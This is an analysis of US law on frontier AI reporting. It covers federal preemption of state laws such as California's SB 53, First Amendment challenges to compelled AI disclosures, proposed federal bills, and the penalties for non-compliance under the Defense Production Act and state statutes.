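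The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, had the separate task of explaining when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. On July 1, 2026, its members voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflict with it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission's theory is right, it hardly affects SB 53, which requires companies to disclose information but does not regulate what their models say.

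### The June 2026 order

Trump's next major AI order, signed on June 2, 2026, gave state law even less to conflict with. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), also from Jenner & Block, describes a program under which developers may submit "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days. Officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered.

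Every step is voluntary for the developer, which chooses whether to ask if its model is covered and whether to submit it. The order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump did not restore the reporting duties he revoked in January 2025. The June order does not address state preemption. Because it covers testing before release and not incidents afterwards, it gives California no incident-reporting rule to accept in place of its own.

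The program may be less voluntary in practice. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued the administration in federal court for records of what the group called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. But informal pressure on a developer does not preempt state law either.

### The task force in court

The Justice Department's best-known case against a state AI law began on April 9, 2026, when xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block a 2024 Colorado statute. The statute required developers and users of AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, schooling, health care and similar matters. xAI's claims, described in National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, included both of the Commerce Clause arguments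 that a frontier developer might make: that the law reached any system affecting even one Coloradan, wherever the company built it, and that the law failed the *Pike* test.

Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the suit, and the court agreed. The department's complaint argued that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies guard against unequal outcomes while exempting efforts to increase diversity. It did not rely on the Commerce Clause. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which do not regulate discrimination.

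The courts never ruled on either complaint. Colorado had already postponed the law once, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement based on notices to consumers. The federal suit may have hastened the change, but the law had faced strong opposition in the state from the start.

As of early December 2026, the department appears not to have sued over any of the three frontier laws or joined anyone else's suit against them. SB 53 had by then been in force for 11 months. The other two had yet to take effect, so the department may still challenge them. Klapper and colleagues also question whether the department has the authority to bring some kinds of action against a state. A developer would be a more natural plaintiff, but Anthropic supported SB 53 and the other large companies have mostly turned to Congress.

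The administration has had more success against bills that had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 would have used California's computing threshold and required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in the primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill. Hochul and Pritzker signed their states' laws despite the order. Such political pressure seems to work best on legislators from the president's own party.

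### National security and the states

SB 53 addresses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which threaten the whole country, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and the army. Trump's December order treats competition with China in AI as a national security priority. Critics therefore argue that states should leave these risks entirely to the federal government.

Even Fiefia partly agrees. At the December panel, he argued that states should keep control of issues such as children's online safety and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This position is odd for someone who wrote a frontier AI bill, but he has said that states are acting because Congress has not.

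The critics' best precedent concerns a California disclosure law. The law, passed in 1999 to help Holocaust survivors and their families collect unpaid insurance claims, required insurers doing business in the state to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. President Bill Clinton then reached agreements with Germany and other governments to handle those claims through negotiated funds. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's diplomacy, even though no federal statute had forbidden it.

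*Garamendi* shows that a president can sometimes displace a state disclosure law without Congress. But the Court relied on agreements with foreign governments and on the long history of presidents settling claims through them. In *Medellín*, it described that line of cases narrowly. Trump's December order is a statement of domestic policy, and SB 53 concerns the safety of Californians, a far more ordinary state interest than insurance policies sold in prewar Europe.

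The claim that national security is solely a federal matter is also too broad. States run police forces, plan for terrorist attacks and regulate chemical plants, and few would argue that the Constitution forbids this. A state would go too far if it tried to control military contracts or exports. California's law avoids controlling military contracts by exempting lawful federal activity and letting federal contracts prevail where they conflict with the law.

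A narrower worry is that state agencies might leak secrets that foreign spies want, since the state's emergency office may hold summaries of dangerous abilities in unreleased models. SB 53 keeps those filings confidential, however, and does not ask for some of the most sensitive information that Biden wanted, such as the location of large computing clusters.

The federal government has powers over frontier models that no state can obstruct. SB 53 did not impede the Commerce Department when it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anyone arguing that state reporting endangers national security would need an example of a federal action that reporting has impeded.

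### The case for a federal statute

People who disagree about preemption can still agree that Congress should act. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, while Schruers wants one standard for all 50 states. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

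A federal statute would be legally firmer than either basis used so far, because the dormant Commerce Clause limits only the states and the dispute over section 705 would no longer matter. Such a law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and a later Congress could repeal it.

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. These four would have the most effect on reporting:

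| Proposal | Status | What developers would report | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In House committees since July 23, 2026 | Safety incidents; catastrophic risks, including from internal use; audit results | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Representative Trahan's revision | Outline released November 19; no full text | The same, with broader incident reporting and disclosures about AI that helps build new AI | Overrides only weaker state laws |
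| Anthropic's draft | Circulated in Congress; published by Politico on October 16 | Safety incidents; public frameworks and transparency reports | Overrides state rules on the same three subjects; stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiators' proposal | Under discussion in September | Proof of reasonable precautions, if the Commerce Department asks | Blocks enforcement of state laws on certain AI risks |

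Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, House members from opposite parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed outside organization that continuously assesses its safety work and has access to unredacted records.

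The FRONTIER Act would give the government earlier warnings than SB 53 does. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, even if no one was hurt. An outside assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model by emergency order.

In return, section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects that the frontier laws cover. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but the wording does not clearly cover them, because a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. Unless Congress clarified the clause, companies and attorneys general would probably litigate over it. Laws that apply to everyone would survive, as would rules on the use of AI, laws protecting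 minors and conditions on state purchases.

The preemption clause had changed before and was changing again in December. An earlier draft of the bill would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under floor preemption, someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which would be hard if a state had shorter deadlines but a narrower definition of an incident.

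Floor preemption could also strengthen state law against Commerce Clause challenges. Congress can consent to state regulation that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, as it did for insurance in 1945, but courts require that consent to be unmistakably clear. A provision expressly allowing states to impose stricter reporting duties on developers in other states would probably be enough, but one that merely declined to preempt state laws might not be.

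Anthropic's draft bill is similar but would give the federal government weaker powers. It would require developers to establish safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a license. The department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a dangerous model.

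Critics of Anthropic's draft bill objected most to its combination of weak federal powers and broad preemption. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so once the states had lost their power to strengthen the rules, only another act of Congress could do it. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had defended Biden's reporting rule, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", and critics doubted that the draft was strong enough to meet that condition. Within days Anthropic conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough"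 and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill, which might let the Commerce Department send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This would go further than Biden's order, which relied on companies' own test results. The other federal bills had less to do with reporting. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

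### A ruling or an act of Congress

A court could decide the question if a company or the Justice Department sued to block one of the state laws, or if California sued a developer for civil penalties and the developer argued that the law was unconstitutional. A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California, but New York and Illinois are in different circuits, so only the Supreme Court could decide for all three. The justices would have to decide whether a state may demand reports about models that a company builds and uses entirely elsewhere, and possibly how much weight *Pike* still has. If California lost on the first point, it would probably lose the internal-use summaries from some out-of-state companies but keep the rest of SB 53.

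An act of Congress could settle more, either by replacing the state laws or by consenting to them, which would remove the Commerce Clause objection. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill imposing new rules on AI companies. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

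## Whether the First Amendment limits either kind of disclosure

A federal statute could end the Commerce Clause dispute, but it would not remove the free speech objection. The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. It limits Congress and the president directly, and the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. A developer could therefore raise this objection to a demand for information from either the Commerce Department or California. The strength of the objection depends on what the company must disclose and who will read it.

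### Three tests for compelled speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts apply one of three tests to a law that makes a company speak. Strict scrutiny is the default for a law that dictates what someone must say. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That usually means showing that no less restrictive measure would work.

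Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, a test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about an electric utility's advertising. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws reviewed under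 this test survive.

Judges disagree about when each test applies. Some count speech as commercial only if it proposes a sale, while others include information that helps customers or investors decide. A minority would limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertising, because the Supreme Court has never applied it to anything else. The choice of test often decides the case, since a safety disclosure requirement could survive *Zauderer* but fail strict scrutiny.

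### What counts as controversial

The choice became harder to predict after the Supreme Court's 5–4 decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) in 2018. California had required licensed clinics serving pregnant women to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed centers to state that they had no medical license. Many of the centers existed to discourage abortion, and they sued.

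The Court held that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It refused to apply *Zauderer* to the licensed clinics' notice because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because it concerned abortion, which was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

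Lower courts have since had to decide how much dispute makes a fact controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about carrying cell phones in their pockets, reasoning that the warning did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. Later panels were stricter and blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. Those warnings had nothing to do with party politics, but scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer that doubts AI will ever cause a catastrophe could cite those rulings.

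### Two California laws on online content

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned reports about content moderation. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state attorney general, who would publish the reports. Among other things, the companies had to say whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they acted on such posts. X sued, and a district judge declined to block the law, relying on *Zauderer*.

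The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies express views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. The panel suggested that a state could still make a company disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. In February 2025 California settled, agreeing not to enforce the contested provisions and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal fees.

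A second case is closer to the confidential parts of the AI laws. California's children's design code, also passed in 2022, required online businesses to assess in writing how their services might harm children and how they would reduce the risk. They had to give these assessments to the attorney general on request, and the state had to keep them confidential. NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued, and in August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against the requirement. The judges applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on" the risk of exposing children to harmful content. California argued that the reports would never become public, but the judges answered that the state had cited no authority for exempting confidential reports from the First Amendment entirely. In March 2025, the district judge granted NetChoice's second request for an injunction (*NetChoice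 v. Bonta*, N.D. Cal. 2025).

### The climate disclosure ruling

The Ninth Circuit gave its most useful guidance on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. California had passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them.

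Business groups sued, arguing that the disclosures were not commercial speech because they did not propose any transaction. The district judge declined to block either law. According to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026), the judge applied *Zauderer* to the emissions figures and intermediate scrutiny to the risk reports. The appeals court divided the requirements differently.

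The panel let California require companies to report their own emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2). It classed these figures as commercial speech because they were facts about the company's operations that bore on investment, lending and insurance. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of the figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The judges did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the requirement would probably survive intermediate scrutiny anyway. California had studies showing that mandatory reporting of this kind cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

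Scope 3 emissions come from a company's supply chain and customers. The panel held that reporting them was not commercial speech because they were too remote from the company's own operations, and that the requirement to report them probably failed strict scrutiny. The figures would often be estimates, and California had no evidence that reporting them would reduce emissions.

SB 261 failed for a reason more relevant to AI. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as subjective judgments on a contested political subject, which companies had to make within a framework set by the state. It thought California could instead encourage voluntary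 disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked both laws entirely. He reasoned that information about a company does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The majority's ruling is not final. It decided only whether the challengers were likely to win, and the parties had until November 23 to seek rehearing. The district judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3.

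### xAI's challenge to a California AI law

The first free speech case about an AI transparency law challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems offered in the state to post high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the company claimed the law took its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, compelled its speech in violation of the First, and was too vague.

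In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case went on. He classified the summaries it requires as commercial speech because they helped people compare models on the market. xAI cited a legislative analysis to argue that the legislature's real aim was to root out bias in training data, but Bernal noted that the cited language came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute did not require any information about bias.

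Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the case too far from misleading advertising to apply *Zauderer*. He used intermediate scrutiny instead, and California won narrowly. He criticized xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026), but also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). The state would have to show that the law was no more extensive than its purpose required, and consumer curiosity would generally not be a good enough purpose.

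xAI appealed. It wants strict scrutiny, partly on the ground that California is discriminating against its viewpoint, while the state and its supporters want a more lenient test than Bernal's. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern among legal experts that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as well. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, took California's side on the test. In the brief it describes on its page Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

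The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, nine days after the climate ruling. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited the climate ruling and a 2025 decision about drug prices. In the drug case, the court upheld an Oregon law that required manufacturers to report economic information about particular drugs, treating the reports as commercial speech. The court had not ruled on the appeal by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

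### Confidential reports to the government

The reports that Biden demanded under section 705 were confidential, as are the incident reports and summaries of internal risk that developers send California under SB 53. Governments require many kinds of confidential reports, from tax returns to drug makers' reports of side effects, and companies rarely challenge them as compelled speech.

The best precedent for the Commerce Department is a 2011 D.C. Circuit decision. An investment firm, Full Value Advisors, objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission what stocks it held. The court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a report that went only to the commission, which it regarded as a very different audience from the public. Under that approach, a developer would have had little chance of resisting a questionnaire about its training runs.

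A developer would have had better prospects in the Ninth Circuit, where most of the leading companies are based, because of the ruling on the children's code. The Ninth Circuit treats disclosures as commercial speech when they inform buyers or investors, and a confidential report informs neither. A judge who followed this reasoning strictly might therefore apply a harsher test to a confidential report than to a public disclosure of the same facts. That seems unlikely in practice, but the court has not ruled it out.

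*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) also shows that a promise of secrecy does not always make a reporting requirement constitutional. California required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3 because it could deter people from joining or supporting a group. The foundation that brought the case later objected to the Commerce Department's AI rule. But the precedent has little bearing on reports about training runs and computing clusters, because they do not reveal anyone's political associations.

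Section 4.2 of the 2023 order asked mostly for facts, such as who held a model's weights and what its red-team tests found. The main exception was in the Commerce Department's proposed rule, which included an open-ended question about national security risks. A company could have objected that this question asked for its opinion.

SB 53's incident reports are also mostly factual. A developer has to use some judgment to explain why an event meets the state's definition, but it is describing something that has already happened. The summaries of internal risk are more vulnerable because they concern possible future harm, as the assessments under the children's code did. California can answer that those assessments made businesses judge other people's speech, while the summaries are about the developer's own models. I think the summary requirement would probably survive because of this distinction,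 but it is the least secure of the confidential requirements.

### Public facts about a model

SB 53's transparency reports resemble the disclosures that courts have been most willing to uphold. They include facts about a product the company sells, such as a model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Customers can use these facts to compare models, as Bernal said they could with the training-data summaries.

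Disclosing restrictions on use could raise the issue in *X Corp.* if the restrictions concern hate speech or political content. But SB 53 requires a developer only to state restrictions it already has, which the *X Corp.* panel thought a state could require. The law does not prescribe categories of harmful speech or require the company to defend its choices.

California would have a strong case under *Zauderer* and a good one under intermediate scrutiny, where its weakness would be a lack of evidence. In the climate case, the state also claimed to be preventing misleading speech, and the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim because the record did not show that companies routinely misled the public. California should therefore not rely on the argument that AI companies deceive their customers unless it can prove that they do.

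### Published safety frameworks

The safety framework and the risk summaries that large developers must include in their transparency reports are the requirements most likely to fail under the First Amendment. Both look more like SB 261's climate risk reports than like emissions figures. The company must explain how it decides that a model might contribute to a catastrophe that has never happened, using the state's definition of catastrophic risk and covering the state's ten topics. A developer could call that a prediction within a state-prescribed framework, which the Ninth Circuit disapproved of in *Sanchez*.

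AI's dangers have also become politically contested, as Trump's clash with AI executives in September 2026 showed. If disagreement among scientists made cancer warnings controversial, disagreement among researchers about AI's dangers would probably make disclosures about them controversial too, and *Zauderer* would not apply.

California's best answer is that SB 53 leaves the conclusions to companies. A developer can set its own danger thresholds and publish a framework explaining why it considers the risk small. The state can also point out that the framework covers the company's own models and precautions, unlike Scope 3 emissions, and that the largest developers had published such documents before the law required them. On this view, a framework describes how the company works, like the existing moderation policies that the *X Corp.* panel would have allowed a state to require companies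 to disclose.

That argument is stronger for some of the ten topics than for others. How a company secures unreleased weights and whether it uses outside evaluators are matters of fact, while how it decides that a capability is too dangerous is a matter of judgment. A court might uphold the factual disclosures and block those that involve judgment, since SB 53 has a severability clause, although judges may be reluctant to strike individual items from a list that the legislature meant as a whole.

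If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have a compelling interest, because preventing mass deaths matters more than informing investors. It would have more trouble showing that publication was the least restrictive way to protect that interest. A developer could argue that the state should instead collect the same documents confidentially or reward companies for publishing voluntarily. The legislature's finding that some developers reported inconsistently despite their promises helps answer the second suggestion. But the state won on Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions disclosure partly because it had measured the effect of disclosure, and nobody can yet measure how much published frameworks reduce the chance of a rare catastrophe.

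The developer could also argue that California should regulate dangerous conduct directly, as the *Sanchez* court suggested for emissions, for example through a ban like SB 1047's on releasing unreasonably risky models. The First Amendment therefore gives legislators a reason to choose heavier regulation, since a duty to make a model safe burdens speech less than a duty to publish an opinion about its safety. SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework raises less of a speech problem because it governs what the company does.

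New York's law might be easier to defend than California's. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has applied *Zauderer* outside deceptive advertising since 2001, when it upheld a Vermont requirement to label light bulbs containing mercury. But it could apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test to a safety framework only if it found the framework purely factual.

### Secrecy under section 705 and SB 53

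Confidentiality rules affect both the burden on a company and its willingness to answer candidly. Section 705's confidentiality clause carries a criminal penalty for leaks and can cover everything from a data center's address to a weapons test result. The president may deem information confidential even when the company has not asked for protection.

California needs two sets of rules because it requires both private filings and public documents. The filings are exempt from public records disclosure without any request from the company, but SB 53 has no criminal penalty for leaks comparable to section 705's. If the Office of Emergency Services passes an incident report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act applies to that copy. That act also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the company would keep some protection.

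SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This makes a claim like xAI's about stolen trade secrets much harder to bring against SB 53. It helps less with compelled speech, because a company may not redact a judgment just because it would rather not make it in public.

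Section 705 gives a company the stronger protection, but it also leaves the public with nothing to read.

### The rulings that would matter

SB 53 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than section 4.2 was. Section 4.2 mainly required companies to report facts, which the government kept confidential, while SB 53 makes companies publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk. The risk depends on what the drafters chose to require, so a state that relied only on confidential incident reports would face little of it. The federal government would face the same objection as California if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

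A decision in xAI's appeal will probably establish which test applies to factual disclosures about AI models, and so whether the transparency reports would survive a First Amendment challenge. It is unlikely to settle whether the frameworks would, because AB 2013 does not require a company to give its opinion of its own risks. A direct challenge to SB 53 would settle that question. xAI is the most plausible challenger, having sued over two state AI laws in less than four months, while Anthropic supported SB 53.

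The Supreme Court could settle more by reviewing the climate case. If it adopted Bennett's narrower view of commercial speech, the published risk assessments would almost certainly face strict scrutiny. If it held instead that a company's account of its own risks is commercial speech, California would need to show only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest, and most of SB 53 would probably survive.

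## What happens to a company that does not comply

A developer that thinks a reporting duty is unlawful can sue to block it, or decline to report and wait for the government to act. Under section 705, federal lawyers can ask a court to order the company to answer, and can prosecute people who willfully refuse. Under the state laws, the state attorney general can sue the company for a civil penalty.

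### From a survey to contempt of court

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would have collected the AI reports, and since 2015 it has had rules for companies that ignore its industrial base surveys. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 702*, a refusal leads through four steps:

1. The bureau sends a survey with a deadline, and every recipient must answer it completely. If the bureau asked for specifics and the company sent only totals, the company has not complied. Extensions are usually for two weeks at most.
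2. If the company does not comply, the bureau may issue a subpoena for the same information.
3. If the company refuses the subpoena, the government may ask a federal district court to order it to answer.
4. If the company disobeys the court, the judge may punish it for contempt.

The U.S. Code gives the U.S. Attorney General control over all litigation under the Act, so the bureau could go to court only if the Justice Department agreed that the case was worth bringing.

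Under section 706 of the Act, the president can ask a court to order compliance without first issuing a subpoena when he judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to. If he proves the violation, the court "shall" grant an order. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that nearly identical wording in a wartime price-control law still left judges some discretion, so a developer could ask for more time or narrower questions.

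The Act does not cap the fines a judge can impose for contempt, which makes the court order the government's strongest means of financial pressure. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit upheld a $350,000 contempt fine against Twitter, which had produced records under a search warrant three days after a court's deadline. The judge had set the fine at $50,000 for the first day and doubled it each day after that. On the same schedule, the total would pass $200 million on the twelfth day.

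The government may need a warrant to inspect a company's premises under Section 705. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need one if the owner objects, and a data center's owner could make the same objection.

A developer could also dispute the subpoena itself. An executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code gives federal agencies the president's subpoena power and lists the parts of the order under which they may use it, such as those on priority orders and industrial expansion. The bureau bases its surveys on section 104 of the order, which is in a part not listed. But the list begins with "shall include", so the government could answer that it is not exhaustive. The government could also use section 706 of the Act, which does not depend on a subpoena.

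The Act gives companies a reason to comply even when they doubt a demand is valid. Section 707 protects anyone who obeys a rule or order under the Act from liability for damages or penalties for doing so, even if a court later strikes it down. Under the bureau's regulations, a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a company from answering. A developer therefore could not cite a promise of secrecy to a cloud provider as grounds for refusing to describe the computing clusters it rents.

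### Reaching developers before a final rule

The 2023 order alone gave the Commerce Department nothing specific to enforce against a company, because the rule setting out what to send, when and to whom never became final.

The department could still send a developer a survey, as it did in January 2024. Existing regulations covered refusals, so a company that ignored that survey risked a subpoena and prosecution even without a new AI rule.

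The survey method has a serious gap because only companies that receive a survey have to answer it. The bureau would have had to know that a developer existed and might be training a large model. The proposed rule would have closed this gap by requiring companies to come forward every quarter. Until that rule was final, a company the bureau had overlooked could stay silent without breaking the law.

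The bureau may also exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year or has no physical presence in the United States. This exemption could cover a well-funded new laboratory that trains a large model within its first year, although the bureau does not have to grant it.

### Criminal punishment for willful refusal

Anyone who willfully fails to comply with section 705 or its regulations faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutors do not need a subpoena or court order first. A company that waits for a judge to rule on its objections therefore takes some risk of prosecution, even if it plans to obey the ruling.

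Justice Department lawyers would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the company had a duty to answer, that it did not answer, and that the failure was willful. In a 1998 case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court explained that willfulness in criminal law generally requires knowing that one's conduct is unlawful. A missed deadline or a misread question would not be enough. The survey's cover page explains the legal duty to respond, which would help prosecutors prove that the company knew it was breaking the law.

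A developer that had told the department in writing why it thought the Act did not cover AI would be harder to convict, because prosecutors would be asking a jury to convict over a question that experienced lawyers dispute. Courts do not always accept a sincere legal disagreement as a defense, however. In tax cases, for example, believing that the tax laws are unconstitutional does not excuse a failure to pay. Seeking a civil order would be a more natural way to test the Act's scope, because the judge could decide the legal question and give the company a chance to comply.

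An executive risks a heavier criminal penalty for answering a survey falsely than for refusing to answer it. The bureau's surveys normally require an authorizing official to certify that the answers are complete and correct. Lying to a federal agency is a felony under a separate statute, with a maximum of five years in prison, while willfully refusing to answer a survey is a misdemeanor.

The $10,000 limit may also understate what a court could impose. The general federal statute on criminal fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, allows up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization for a misdemeanor of this grade, unless the law creating the offense expressly exempts it. Section 705 does not appear to do so. Federal agencies still state the lower figure in their rules, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency does in *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (eCFR).

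Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000. H.R. 7688, a bill to renew and amend the Act, would raise it to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would apply the same increase to the fine for officials who leak confidential information. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

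Section 706 lets prosecutors charge a company for violations it committed before an order or regulation ended, and the usual time limit for federal crimes is five years. In theory, prosecutors could until early 2029 charge a company that willfully ignored the January 2024 survey, but this would require an administration that wanted to punish disobedience to an order Trump had revoked.

### What the state laws punish

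Under SB 53, the California attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of violation:

- **Missing or deficient documents.** The developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, or the document does not meet the law's requirements. A framework that leaves out one of the ten required topics would count.
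- **False statements.** The developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with its framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.
- **Unreported incidents.** The developer does not report a critical safety incident as the law requires.
- **Broken commitments.** The developer does not comply with its own published framework.

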